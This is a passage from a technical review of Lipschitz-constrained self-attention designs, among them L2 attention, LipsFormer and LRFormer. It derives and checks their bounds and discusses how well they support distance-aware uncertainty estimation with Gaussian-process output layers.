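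The proof requires the query and key matrices to be equal. Let $y_j$ be the query of token $j$, rescaled so that its weight is proportional to $e^{-\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$. Then

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\|y_j-y_i\|^2 \le c_n, \qquad\text{where } c_n e^{c_n+1} = n-1.$$

Each token is at distance zero from itself, so its own term in the softmax denominator is always 1. This keeps the attention-weighted average of the squared distances from exceeding a limit $c_n$. The average is largest when all the other tokens lie at a squared distance of $1+c_n$, which is far away but still close enough for them to have some weight. The limit is 0.46 for 3 tokens, 2.63 for 100 and 6.36 for 10,000. For the tokens $(0, 10, -10)$ with unit weights, the slope of the first output in the first token is 67 with dot products and about 1 with squared distances.

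If the query and key matrices differ, a token's query can again be equally far from every key. For example, with a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 1, a token at 10 has its query at 20 and its key at 10. If all the other tokens are at 30, every key is 10 units from that query, so attention is uniform. A small movement of the first token then shifts attention between values 20 units apart. Multiplying every token by ten makes the slope of the output with respect to that token about a hundred times larger.

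L2 attention also multiplies each head's output by $W_QW_Q^\top/\sqrt d$, which the proof needs. With one head and weight matrices of norm 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\,(4c_n+1).$$

For $d = 64$, this bound is 14 for 100 tokens and 331 for 10,000, and it grows roughly as $\sqrt n \log n$. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the bound grows only as $\log n$. Kim and colleagues searched numerically for inputs where the layer's slope is steep, using 100 to 1,000 tokens, and the slopes they found also grew at about the rate of $\log n$.

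"The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention" makes an attention block invertible by dividing the layer by the smaller bound, which applies when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference. The residual-block proof also works for this distance because it uses only the triangle inequality. If the attention branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 under this distance, the block keeps at least half of the largest coordinate difference between two inputs. A Gaussian process uses straight-line distance, and converting the guarantee can weaken it by a factor of up to $\sqrt{nD}$ for $n$ tokens with $D$ coordinates each. For 100 tokens with 64 coordinates each, that factor is 80.

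### The cost on Penn Treebank

Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table gives the lowest test loss (negative log-likelihood) each model reached with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | 2 layers | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.032 | 1.017 | failed | failed | failed |
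| L2, equal query and key matrices | 1.168 | 1.040 | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.027 | 1.034 |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.135 | 1.079 | 1.060 | 1.029 | 1.031 |

L2 attention with equal matrices reached the lowest loss, 1.008, because it could use more layers than dot-product attention, which did best with 8. The contractive version was clearly worse with few layers and needed 16 to reach 1.029, about the loss of a 4-layer dot-product model. In the models that Kim and colleagues timed, its training time grew almost in proportion to depth, from 37 seconds per epoch with one layer to 127 with five, so a 16-layer version would take about four times as long to train as the 4-layer dot-product model.

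A separate comparison with tuned learning-rate schedules isolates each change. Replacing dot products with distances made almost no difference to the loss. Making the query and key matrices equal raised the loss slightly, and adding parameters to compensate did not help. Dividing by the bound reduced performance the most at a given depth.

These models do not satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition end to end. Kim and colleagues changed only the attention layers, so the feedforward networks and layer normalisation could still map different inputs to the same output. They suggest replacing layer normalisation with an invertible operation.

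### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer*, the vision transformer that Qi and colleagues designed for stable training, takes a different approach. Its attention layer rescales every query, key and value to a length of almost 1, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

$$\nu\,\mathrm{softmax}(\tau QK^\top)V, \qquad q_i = \frac{x_iW_Q}{\sqrt{\|x_iW_Q\|^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The keys and values have the same form. The scores are now cosines multiplied by $\tau$, so large tokens can't produce large scores. The query and key matrices may differ, and the layer is Lipschitz as long as the weight matrices have bounded norms:

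$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \frac{2\nu(n-1)\tau\bigl(n\|W_K\|+\|W_Q\|\bigr) + 2n\nu\|W_V\|}{\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

This bound is finite but very large: 76 million with 100 tokens, unit norms, $\nu = 1$, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the paper's setting of $\tau = 12$. The layer's true constant is probably much smaller, but the factor $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ can't be removed. If all the tokens are identical, the layer returns $\nu$ times their rescaled value, whatever the attention weights are. When the tokens are near zero, that value changes $\|W_V\|/\sqrt\epsilon$ times as fast as they do, so the layer's constant is at least 316 in this example.

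LipsFormer also multiplies each residual branch by a learned weight $\alpha$, which starts at $1/M$ in a network with $M$ branches. If no branch has a Lipschitz constant above $\kappa$ before this weighting, the whole network's constant is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M \le e^\kappa.$$

Qi and colleagues prove only this upper bound, but the same assumptions imply a lower one when $\kappa < M$. Each weighted branch can cancel at most a fraction $\kappa/M$ of the distance that its shortcut carries, so the $M$ blocks together preserve at least

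$$\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M$$

of every distance, which approaches $e^{-\kappa}$ as $M$ grows. The table gives both factors for 24 branches.

| $\kappa$ | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.0037 | 94 |
| 10 | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4,270 |

For $\kappa = 2$, inputs 16 units apart have features at least 2 units apart, which is enough for a Gaussian process to distinguish them. With twelve ordinary residual blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the inputs had to be 8,192 units apart for the same guarantee. Weighting the branches by $1/M$ helps because adding blocks no longer weakens the bound.

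The actual LipsFormer does not meet these assumptions, for several reasons:

- **Attention.** A constant of 316 or more is far above $M = 24$, so the lower bound disappears unless $\nu$ is below about 0.08.
- **Training.** The guarantee applies to the initial weights. Training changes both the weight matrices and $\alpha$, whose average size grows before levelling off. Qi and colleagues note that one could restrict these values but did not do so.
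- **Patch merging.** Between stages, a strided convolution turns each square of four tokens into one token with twice as many coordinates. This halves the number of values. The smallest CSwin-based model starts with 150,528 pixel values and has 25,088 numbers in its last stage, so by the theorem about dimensions it cannot be bi-Lipschitz.
- **Normalisation.** LipsFormer's CenterNorm subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates after the shortcut and branch have been added. Two tokens that differ by the same amount in every coordinate therefore become identical.

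CenterNorm weakens the lower Lipschitz bound less than layer normalisation does. After the first subtraction every token has mean zero, so later subtractions remove only the mean that the branches add, and the lower bound holds among mean-zero tokens. This assumes that CenterNorm's learned scales stay equal across coordinates, because unequal scales can reintroduce a mean, and subtracting it shrinks some distances again.

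On ImageNet, LipsFormer was slightly more accurate than the models it modifies. The smallest version reached 83.5 per cent, against 82.7 for the original CSwin transformer, and the largest reached 84.6 against 84.2. Part of the gain comes from LipsFormer's slightly higher parameter count and extra convolutions. In shorter training runs, removing the convolutions reduced accuracy from 81.6 to 80.7 per cent. L2 attention reached 81.3 per cent in the same architecture, while training with dot-product attention diverged. A finite Lipschitz constant therefore need not reduce accuracy if its size is not restricted during training.

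### Shrinking the attention scores

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the dot product but divide the scores by a number that depends on the input. For a transformer, the normalised scores are

$$\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\max\{uv,\,uw,\,vw\}},$$

where $u$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the queries, $v$ is the length of the longest key and $w$ the length of the longest value.

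Their general theorem explains the choice of divisor. Attention multiplies a change in the scores by the values, so the scores must respond more weakly as the inputs grow. The theorem requires the normalised scores to stay below a constant $a$ and their slopes to shrink in proportion to input size. It also limits the slope of the divisor itself. An attention layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs then has

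$$\mathrm{Lip} \le e^a\sqrt{\frac mn} + a\sqrt 8.$$

The transformer version satisfies the conditions with $a = \sqrt3$. Since $m = n$ there, the bound is 10.6 for any number of tokens. This bound covers changes in the queries, keys and values taken together. If the three matrices that compute them have norm 1, the bound for changes in the tokens is at most $\sqrt3$ times as large, or 18.3. Multiplying the branch by 0.05 would then make it contractive at every sequence length.

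For the tokens $(0, t, -t)$ with unit weights, the divisor is $\sqrt2\,t^2$, which cancels the growth of the variance. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is therefore $1/3 + \sqrt2/3 = 0.80$ for every $t$.

However, in long sequences the layer loses most of its ability to select tokens and does little more than average them. If $n$ queries have equal length, each has length $u/\sqrt n$, so no score can exceed $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 tokens, the largest attention weight in a row is at most 1.22 times the smallest, and with 10,000 tokens at most 1.02 times. Castin and colleagues also conclude from their measurements on dot-product attention that a Lipschitz constraint independent of sequence length is hard to design.

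Dasoulas and colleagues mainly tested graph attention networks, where each node attends to its neighbours. In these networks the query is a learned parameter and the divisor is smaller, so scores can reach 1 regardless of the number of neighbours. The task below is to classify scientific papers in Cora, a citation network.

| Network | Accuracy, 15 layers | Accuracy, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention | 38.2% | 29.5% |
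| With shortcuts | 76.1% | 63.5% |
| With normalised scores | 79.4% | 69.3% |
| With both | 80.2% | 69.4% |

The normalisation makes deep networks trainable, but shortcuts alone provide most of the improvement at 15 layers. An ordinary graph attention network with 2 layers reached 82.3 per cent on the same data, so depth was not useful there. Depth helped when Dasoulas and colleagues removed the features of all the unlabelled nodes, because information then had to travel further through the graph. Normalising the scores in this setting raised the best accuracy on Cora from 65.3 per cent with 4 layers to 75.3 per cent with 11.

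### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, make the variance harmless by subtracting it. Their layer updates a query $x$ using context tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$\Gamma(x) = x - \eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j, \qquad p_j \propto e^{\langle x,\,Ay_j\rangle}.$$

The same matrix $A$ determines both the scores and the values. The attention-weighted sum of the values is then the gradient with respect to $x$ of a convex function, the logarithm of the average of $e^{\langle x, Ay_j\rangle}$. The layer takes one step of gradient descent on this function.

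If the context stays fixed, the layer's Jacobian with respect to the query is $I - \eta C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of $C$ lie between 0 and $S$, the largest value of $\|Ay\|^2$ in the permitted range of tokens. If $\eta \le 2/S$, the eigenvalues of $I - \eta C$ therefore lie between $-1$ and 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two queries.

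A smaller step also gives a lower bound, although Furuya and colleagues do not need one. If $\eta < 1/S$, every eigenvalue is at least $1 - \eta S$, so the layer preserves at least that fraction of the distance between two queries. With $A = 1$ and context tokens at 10 and $-10$, $S$ is 100 and the slope at $x = 0$ is $1 - 100\eta$, which is 0.5 for $\eta = 0.005$ and zero for $\eta = 0.01$.

These bounds do not apply to a whole sequence, because changing a token changes both a query and the context. Suppose every token lies between $-1$ and 1, $A = 0.5$ and $\eta = 2$. Then $S = 0.25$, and for a fixed context the layer keeps at least half the distance between queries. But if all the tokens equal $x$, each output is $x - 2 \times 0.5x = 0$, so the layer maps every constant sequence to zero. Furuya and colleagues prove that the output is also Lipschitz in the context, with a finite constant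 that depends on the range of the tokens, but this is again only an upper bound.

Their main theorem is about functions that return one number from a query and a context, and that are 1-Lipschitz in the query and $C$-Lipschitz in the context. On a bounded range of tokens, transformers built from these attention layers and similar feedforward layers can approximate any such function to any accuracy while obeying the same two Lipschitz limits. The result holds for any number of tokens because the proof treats the context as a probability distribution. It measures changes in the context by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

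The theorem implies that the architecture excludes none of the functions within these limits. It does not establish how large the transformer must be or whether training would find it. It also covers only single-number outputs, not feature vectors. Furuya and colleagues note that the permitted step size depends on the range of tokens entering each layer, which is hard to determine in practice.

### Limiting the weights throughout training

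Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose Lipschitz bound held after every update. They removed layer normalisation and made two changes to the architecture. With $N$ residual blocks, each block computes a weighted average,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N f(x),$$

so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if the constant of $f$ is. The attention layer divides its scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and its output by 3. This makes it 1-Lipschitz when the weight norms are 1 and every token has a root-mean-square coordinate of at most 1.

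Dividing query-key dot products by $d$ limits how sharply attention can focus. If the dot products lie between $-d$ and $d$, the scores lie between $-1$ and $1$, so one token can receive at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight as another. With the usual divisor of $\sqrt d$ and $d = 64$, the ratio could reach $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million.

After each training step, the method also limits the singular values of the weight matrices. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix, whereas a "spectral cap" reduces only the singular values above the limit. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and the limit is 2, normalisation gives 2 and 0.67, while an exact cap gives 2 and 1. Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials, which are faster to compute than the singular values. Both methods worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral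 norm.

The next table shows how often models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |
| Norms up to 8, spectral cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Norms up to 8, spectral normalisation | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
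| Norms up to 16, spectral normalisation | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

To match the ordinary transformer, the Lipschitz-bounded model needed four times as many training tokens and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to offer useful protection. The bound is the product of every layer's worst case, so the network's real sensitivity is probably much lower. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the bounded model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

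On the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a three-layer model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for the published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. Shallow models can therefore perform well with small bounds, but this becomes harder as depth increases.

The model with a bound of 10 is the most relevant to SNGP, because its blocks appear to satisfy a lower bound as well. If $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, the weighted average preserves at least

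$$\frac{N-1}{N} - \frac1N = 1 - \frac2N$$

of every distance. Over 24 blocks with $N = 24$, the lower factor is 0.12 and the upper factor is 1. Newhouse and colleagues do not derive this lower bound, which applies between the token embeddings and the last hidden layer, with distance measured at the token that changes most. The accuracy of 21.2 per cent gives some idea of what such a guarantee costs a language model, although limiting the upper bound may account for most of the loss. With weight norms of 8 or 16, $f$ can have a constant far above 1 and the lower bound disappears.

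### Repeated blocks and balanced attention

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) derives weight limits for transformers that apply one block many times. Its attention layer comes from the Sinkformer, an earlier design that rescales the attention matrix until its columns, as well as its rows, sum to 1. This prevents 100 tokens from all giving their full weight to one token, because that token's column would sum to 100. Since its rows and columns all sum to 1, the rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so averaging with fixed attention weights never increases distances. Pethick also limits the weight matrices and normalises the inputs, which bounds the effect of changes in the attention weights. The resulting bound does not grow with the number of tokens.

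Pethick's analysis also covers feedforward networks, where many current transformers use SwiGLU. SwiGLU multiplies two linear functions of a token after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU. For large positive inputs, the product grows like $x^2$, so SwiGLU has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, even when its matrices have small spectral norms. Pethick bounds the constant by normalising the input and limiting the matrices' spectral norms and the lengths of their rows. An optimiser based on these limits trained a small language model faster than Muon at the same computation per step.

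The repeated block offers an unusual route to a bi-Lipschitz map. Let $u$ be the encoded input and $T$ the function that the block computes. One version of the model repeats

$$z \leftarrow \beta u + (1-\beta)\,T(z).$$

Suppose $T$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, and $q = (1-\beta)L$ is below 1. Pethick proves that $z$ then converges to a single point, whatever its starting value. At that point, $\beta u = z - (1-\beta)T(z)$. Taking two inputs and applying the triangle inequality gives a result that Pethick does not state:

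$$\frac{\beta}{1+q}\,\|u-u'\| \;\le\; \|z-z'\| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-q}\,\|u-u'\|.$$

For $\beta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the factors are 1/3 and 1, however many times the block runs to reach convergence. $T$ need not be contractive, because $L$ can take any value below 2.

However, a Gaussian process would have to use $z$ as its features, because $T(z)$ can be the same for different inputs. Suppose $T$ moves any number to the nearest point between 0 and 1. The inputs 2 and 5 converge to $z = 1.5$ and $z = 3$, but $T(z)$ is 1 for both. In the recurrent models that Pethick analyses, the decoder receives $T(z)$. Pethick also proposes reducing $\beta$ slowly towards zero, so that the model converges to the fixed point of $T$ nearest to the input. Both inputs in this example would then converge to 1, so the lower bound would no longer hold.

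### Why most designs omit the lower bound

Most of this research aims at stable training or robustness, which require only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In their survey, Luo and colleagues say that Lipschitz continuity governs robustness, generalisation and optimisation, and treat it as an upper limit on how strongly a network responds to changes in its input. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness on two small CIFAR-10 networks without attention, both about 45 per cent accurate. The network with a bound of 15 kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes than the one with a bound of 7,619.

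Discarding information can help robustness, because an attacker cannot exploit a feature that the network ignores. 1-Lipschitz networks commonly use matrices whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Luo and colleagues note that such a matrix sends some directions to zero if it has fewer rows than columns. The upper bound still holds, but a Gaussian process would treat an unfamiliar input as familiar if it differed from the training data only in those directions.

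Kim and colleagues come closest to SNGP's requirement because they wanted invertible networks, which must keep different inputs apart. They had generative models in mind, and they measured language-modelling loss and how accurately the network can reconstruct its inputs. They did not test whether the network's features help to detect unfamiliar inputs.

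## Attention designs made for distance-aware uncertainty

LRFormer is a transformer whose attention layers are meant to satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition, so that a Gaussian-process output layer can rely on the distances between features. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* introduced it. Ye, Ma and Cao (2023) presented an earlier workshop version, the Transformer Gaussian Process (TGP), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deterministic Vision Transformer*. They named its attention layer CoBiLiR, for contractive bi-Lipschitz regularisation. Both versions use the same formula for attention scores. A later design, the distance-informed neural process, uses a separate encoder to preserve distances and computes attention from the encoder's output.

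### The score formula

LRFormer's score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = -\frac{\alpha\,\|x_iW_Q - x_jW_K\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_k\|x_k\|}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance used in L2 attention. The divisor, adapted from the theorem by Dasoulas and colleagues, is the product of $\|Q\|_F$, the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the queries, and the length of the longest token. Since $\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2q^\top k + \|k\|^2$, the layer can reuse the matrix product of ordinary attention and needs little extra computation.

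The scalar $\alpha$ determines how sharply attention can focus. LRFormer divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, and a class token makes 197 tokens. If all tokens, queries and keys have length 1, then $\|Q\|_F$ is about 14 and no squared distance exceeds 4, so the scores lie between $-0.285\alpha$ and 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the largest attention weight in a row is at most 1.33 times the smallest, which is close to plain averaging. With $\alpha = 100$, the ratio can reach about $2 \times 10^{12}$. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 reflects this difference:

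| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% | 1.706 |
| 100 | 66.0% | 1.371 |
| 500 | 64.0% | 1.404 |
| 1,000 | 62.1% | 1.426 |

The main experiments nevertheless use $\alpha = 500$ for CIFAR-100 and $\alpha = 1{,}000$ for CIFAR-10. The paper recommends the highest $\alpha$ that keeps predictive performance, which means the weakest constraint. Liu and colleagues gave the opposite advice for SNGP's bound $c$, recommending the smallest value that keeps accuracy.

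Limiting the Lipschitz constant of each block, which is the most it can stretch distances, should restrain the growth of the logits. Logits tend to grow during training because larger ones reduce the loss on examples that the network already classifies correctly. Tripling every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises a two-class confidence of 0.88 to 0.998. However, LRFormer normalises only the attention scores, so the value matrices, feedforward networks and output layer can still enlarge the logits. The need to restrain logits also justifies only an upper bound on stretching, not the lower bound that would keep distant inputs apart.

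The Gaussian process output layer is optional in LRFormer and standard in TGP. It copies SNGP's layer with the 2020 settings, which don't penalise the output weights, so the logits need not decay far from the training data.

### Separate query and key weights

Kim and colleagues needed equal query and key matrices to prove that L2 attention is Lipschitz. Ye and colleagues set the keys equal to the queries in a figure caption, but the formulas in both papers use separate matrices. LRFormer's divisor may make equal matrices unnecessary, but that depends on whether all the queries can be zero at once.

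The divisor stops the slopes from growing with token size. Multiplying every token by $t$ multiplies both the squared distances and the divisor by $t^2$, so the scores stay the same. The values and the output grow by a factor of $t$, so the slopes at the larger input equal those at the original.

The earlier counterexample to L2 attention used a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 1. With two scalar tokens and a value weight of 1, the slope of the first output in the first token is:

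| Score | Tokens (10, 30) | Tokens (100, 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 300 | 30,000 |
| LRFormer, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| LRFormer, $\alpha = 100$ | 16 | 16 |
| LRFormer, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | 159 | 159 |

If $W_Q$ is invertible, the queries are all zero only when the tokens are all zero, and the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. In multi-head attention, each head's queries usually have fewer coordinates than the tokens. Many non-zero tokens then have a query of zero, and the divisor can approach zero while the keys stay large.

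Suppose the query reads a token's first coordinate and the key reads its second. Take the tokens $(\varepsilon, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with $\alpha = 100$ and a value matrix that leaves tokens unchanged. For the first token, the difference between the two scores is

$$S_{11} - S_{12} \approx \frac{100\,\bigl[(\varepsilon+1)^2 - (\varepsilon-1)^2\bigr]}{|\varepsilon|} = \frac{400\,\varepsilon}{|\varepsilon|}.$$

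This is about 400 for any small positive $\varepsilon$ and about $-400$ for any small negative one. Changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ therefore moves all of the first token's attention from itself to the other token, and its output jumps by 2 units. The jump stays the same size however small the change in $\varepsilon$, so the layer is discontinuous at $\varepsilon = 0$.

*SpecFormer* argues that a practical analysis of attention needs to consider only bounded inputs. This is a fair defence of dot-product attention, which has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set, but it does not help here because both tokens have a length of about 1, so they are already bounded. Real photographs are probably far from this case, since the queries of all 197 tokens would have to be close to zero at once. Computing $\|Q\|_F$ across all the heads would also avoid the problem if the combined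 query matrix were invertible.

Using the same matrix for queries and keys removes the discontinuity. The distance between any two queries is at most $\sqrt2\,\|Q\|_F$, so the numerator shrinks faster than the divisor as the queries approach zero. If both matrices in the example select the first coordinate, the scores in the first row are 0 and about $-0.1$ whether $\varepsilon$ is $0.001$ or $-0.001$, and the attention weights are the same in both cases.

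### The stated upper bounds

The supplement to *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* derives the constant

$$L_{\mathrm{LRSA}} \le \frac{6\alpha}{\|X\|_F}\cdot\frac{(\|W_Q\| + \|W_K\|)^2}{\|W_Q\|_F},$$

where LRSA stands for the paper's Lipschitz regularised self-attention. This value depends on the input and grows without limit as the tokens approach zero, so it is not a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. Luo and colleagues point out that the bound for L2 attention, by contrast, depends on the number of tokens but not on their size.

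The derivation bounds only the slopes of the attention weights, although the layer's output also depends on the values that these weights multiply. It treats $\|Q\|_F$ as a constant when differentiating, although the queries change with the input. The last step replaces $\|XW_Q\|_F$ in a denominator with $\|X\|_F\|W_Q\|_F$, which is valid only if $\|XW_Q\|_F \ge \|X\|_F\|W_Q\|_F$, but in general the inequality runs the other way.

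In the discontinuous example, with unit weights and $\alpha = 100$, the formula gives a constant of about 1,697. Two inputs with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = -0.0001$ are 0.0002 apart, so an attention weight should change by at most 0.34 between them, but it changes by almost 1.

The theorem by Dasoulas and colleagues would not give a useful constant at these settings either. Its bound contains the factor $e^a$, where $a$ is the limit on the scores. Even if LRFormer's scores met the theorem's conditions with $a = 100$, this factor would be about $3 \times 10^{43}$.

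For a complete layer, the paper combines the attention constant with those of the two layer normalisations, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and the feedforward matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$L_{\mathrm{layer}} = \eta_1\eta_2\,(1 + L_{\mathrm{LRSA}})\,(1 + 1.129\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|).$$

The number 1.129 is the maximum slope of GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. The normalisation constants make this bound very large. The two-moons network has 9 layers and tokens with 24 coordinates, so with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and feedforward norms of 1, the bound for the whole network is about $10^{73}$, even if attention contributes nothing.

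### The missing lower bound

Neither paper derives a limit on how much the attention layer can shrink distances, although both describe the layer as bi-Lipschitz. Ye and colleagues say they normalise by a "theoretical lower bound of the Lipschitz constant". Such a bound would give a minimum for the layer's greatest stretch, which does not protect against feature collapse.

A small $\alpha$ does not make the attention branch contractive. If every token equals $x$, the attention output is $xW_V$ whatever the scores are, because every weighted average of identical values is the same. With $W_V = -I$, adding the shortcut gives zero, so the block maps every sequence of identical tokens to the same point. Preventing this requires a limit on the value matrix, which LRFormer does not impose.

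LRFormer also normalises after each addition (post-norm), which, combined with the new scores, can discard the input's overall scale. Multiplying every token by 100 leaves the attention weights unchanged, so if the layer has no bias terms, the sum of shortcut and attention is also multiplied by 100. Layer normalisation then removes this factor, so the layer gives $X$ and $100X$ the same output, apart from the effect of the normalisation's small constant $\epsilon$. In an ordinary post-norm transformer, the larger input would at least change the attention weights. In practice, this probably affects only the first layer, because later layers receive tokens that already have a standard size.

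### Results against published baselines

The main experiments compare the results of a 12-layer LRFormer with figures copied from earlier papers. On CIFAR-10, LRFormer reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.012, compared with 95.9 per cent and 0.018 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 85.2 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for SNGP.

| Training data and OOD set | SNGP, AUPR | LRFormer, AUPR |
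|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.923 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.777 |

The SNGP figures come from wide residual networks trained on CIFAR alone. LRFormer has a different architecture, enlarges the images to 224 pixels and apparently starts from pretrained weights. The LRFormer paper says it used no models pretrained on extra data, but it lists a pretraining learning rate, and its supplement describes pretraining on ImageNet. Ye and colleagues say that all of TGP except the attention layers started from ImageNet weights. Their small TGP has the same accuracy, ECE, log loss and AUPR as LRFormer in every row, although they report five random seeds and the later paper ten. Both sets of results therefore appear to describe the same pretrained model.

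This comparison cannot separate the effect of the new attention from the effects of pretraining and architecture. It also shows little sign of progress on near-OOD inputs. TGP's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 was 0.799, almost the same as the 0.798 that Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 for SNGP on a convolutional network.

### The shared six-layer transformer

In a smaller experiment, every method uses the same six-layer transformer, trained from scratch with the same optimiser. The OOD set is SVHN, and the baselines' uncertainty score is the entropy of their predicted probabilities.

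| Training data and method | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain transformer | 85.9% | 0.697 | 0.755 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, DUE | 85.6% | 0.534 | 0.835 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, SNGP | 85.4% | 0.493 | 0.828 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, LRFormer | 85.3% | 0.445 | 0.850 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, plain transformer | 63.0% | 1.786 | 0.783 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, SNGP | 63.0% | 1.541 | 0.813 ± 0.01 |
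| CIFAR-100, LRFormer | 64.0% | 1.404 | 0.842 ± 0.01 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, LRFormer's lead over SNGP is about 1.2 standard errors on CIFAR-10, which could easily be due to chance, and about 6 on CIFAR-100. LRFormer also has lower log loss on both data sets. DUE has no CIFAR-100 result because its training did not converge.

The paper states that LRFormer was more accurate than the plain transformer on CIFAR-10, but the table shows 85.3 per cent for LRFormer and 85.9 per cent for the plain transformer. The corresponding sentence by Ye and colleagues refers to CIFAR-100, where the table does show a gain, so the later version probably names the wrong data set.

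The SNGP baseline may also be incomplete. In the workshop experiment with a very small vision transformer, Ye and colleagues gave SNGP and DUE only their GP output layers and left the hidden layers unconstrained. The later paper does not describe its version. If it followed the same design, the baseline is DNN-GP, and the GP layer alone accounts for gains of 0.072 and 0.030 over the plain transformer. LRFormer adds a further 0.023 and 0.029. Neither paper tests the new attention with and without the GP layer, so their separate contributions remain uncertain.

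Loading ImageNet weights into LRFormer's feedforward networks and position embeddings raised its AUROC from 0.850 to 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.842 to 0.869 on CIFAR-100. This gain from pretraining was larger than LRFormer's lead over SNGP on CIFAR-10 and about the same on CIFAR-100. The experiment does not include a pretrained plain transformer, which might have improved as much.

### Calibration with different attention layers

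Another experiment on CIFAR-100 replaces only the attention layer. Each figure comes from a stage of training when accuracy was about 85 per cent.

| Attention | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
| L2 | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Cosine, from LipsFormer | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| LRFormer | 0.018 | 0.538 |

LRFormer is best on both measures, but the ranking does not follow the strength of the guarantees. L2 attention with equal matrices has a proven Lipschitz constant, yet its ECE is higher than LRFormer's. Cosine attention more than halves the ECE of dot-product attention but has the highest log loss. The paper reports the best test values reached during training, without spreads, so selection on the test data may have favoured some layers. It also does not compare the four layers with an ordinary transformer with a tuned temperature, or report their OOD detection.

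On the two-moons data, a heat map of LRFormer's uncertainty follows the crescents closely, while SNGP's still shows some influence of the decision boundary. The paper attributes the closer fit to the bi-Lipschitz constraint in LRFormer's attention layers, but it does not explain how it turned each two-coordinate point into tokens. If each point became a single token, the attention weight would always be 1, so the score formula could not have affected the result.

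Castin and colleagues cite LRFormer, as does *LiST* (2026), a Lipschitz training method aimed at robustness and calibration. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) notes that SNGP's guarantees do not extend to attention, and includes L2 attention as a baseline on HAM10000, a skin-lesion photograph dataset. The most informative test of LRFormer would compare it with a plain transformer, with both starting from the same pretrained weights and using a GP output layer.

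### A distance-preserving encoder outside attention

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) uses attention to compare inputs with each other, whereas a transformer layer compares the tokens within one input. A neural process is a network that receives a "context set" of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new inputs, called targets. For image classification, the context set at test time is 100 training images.

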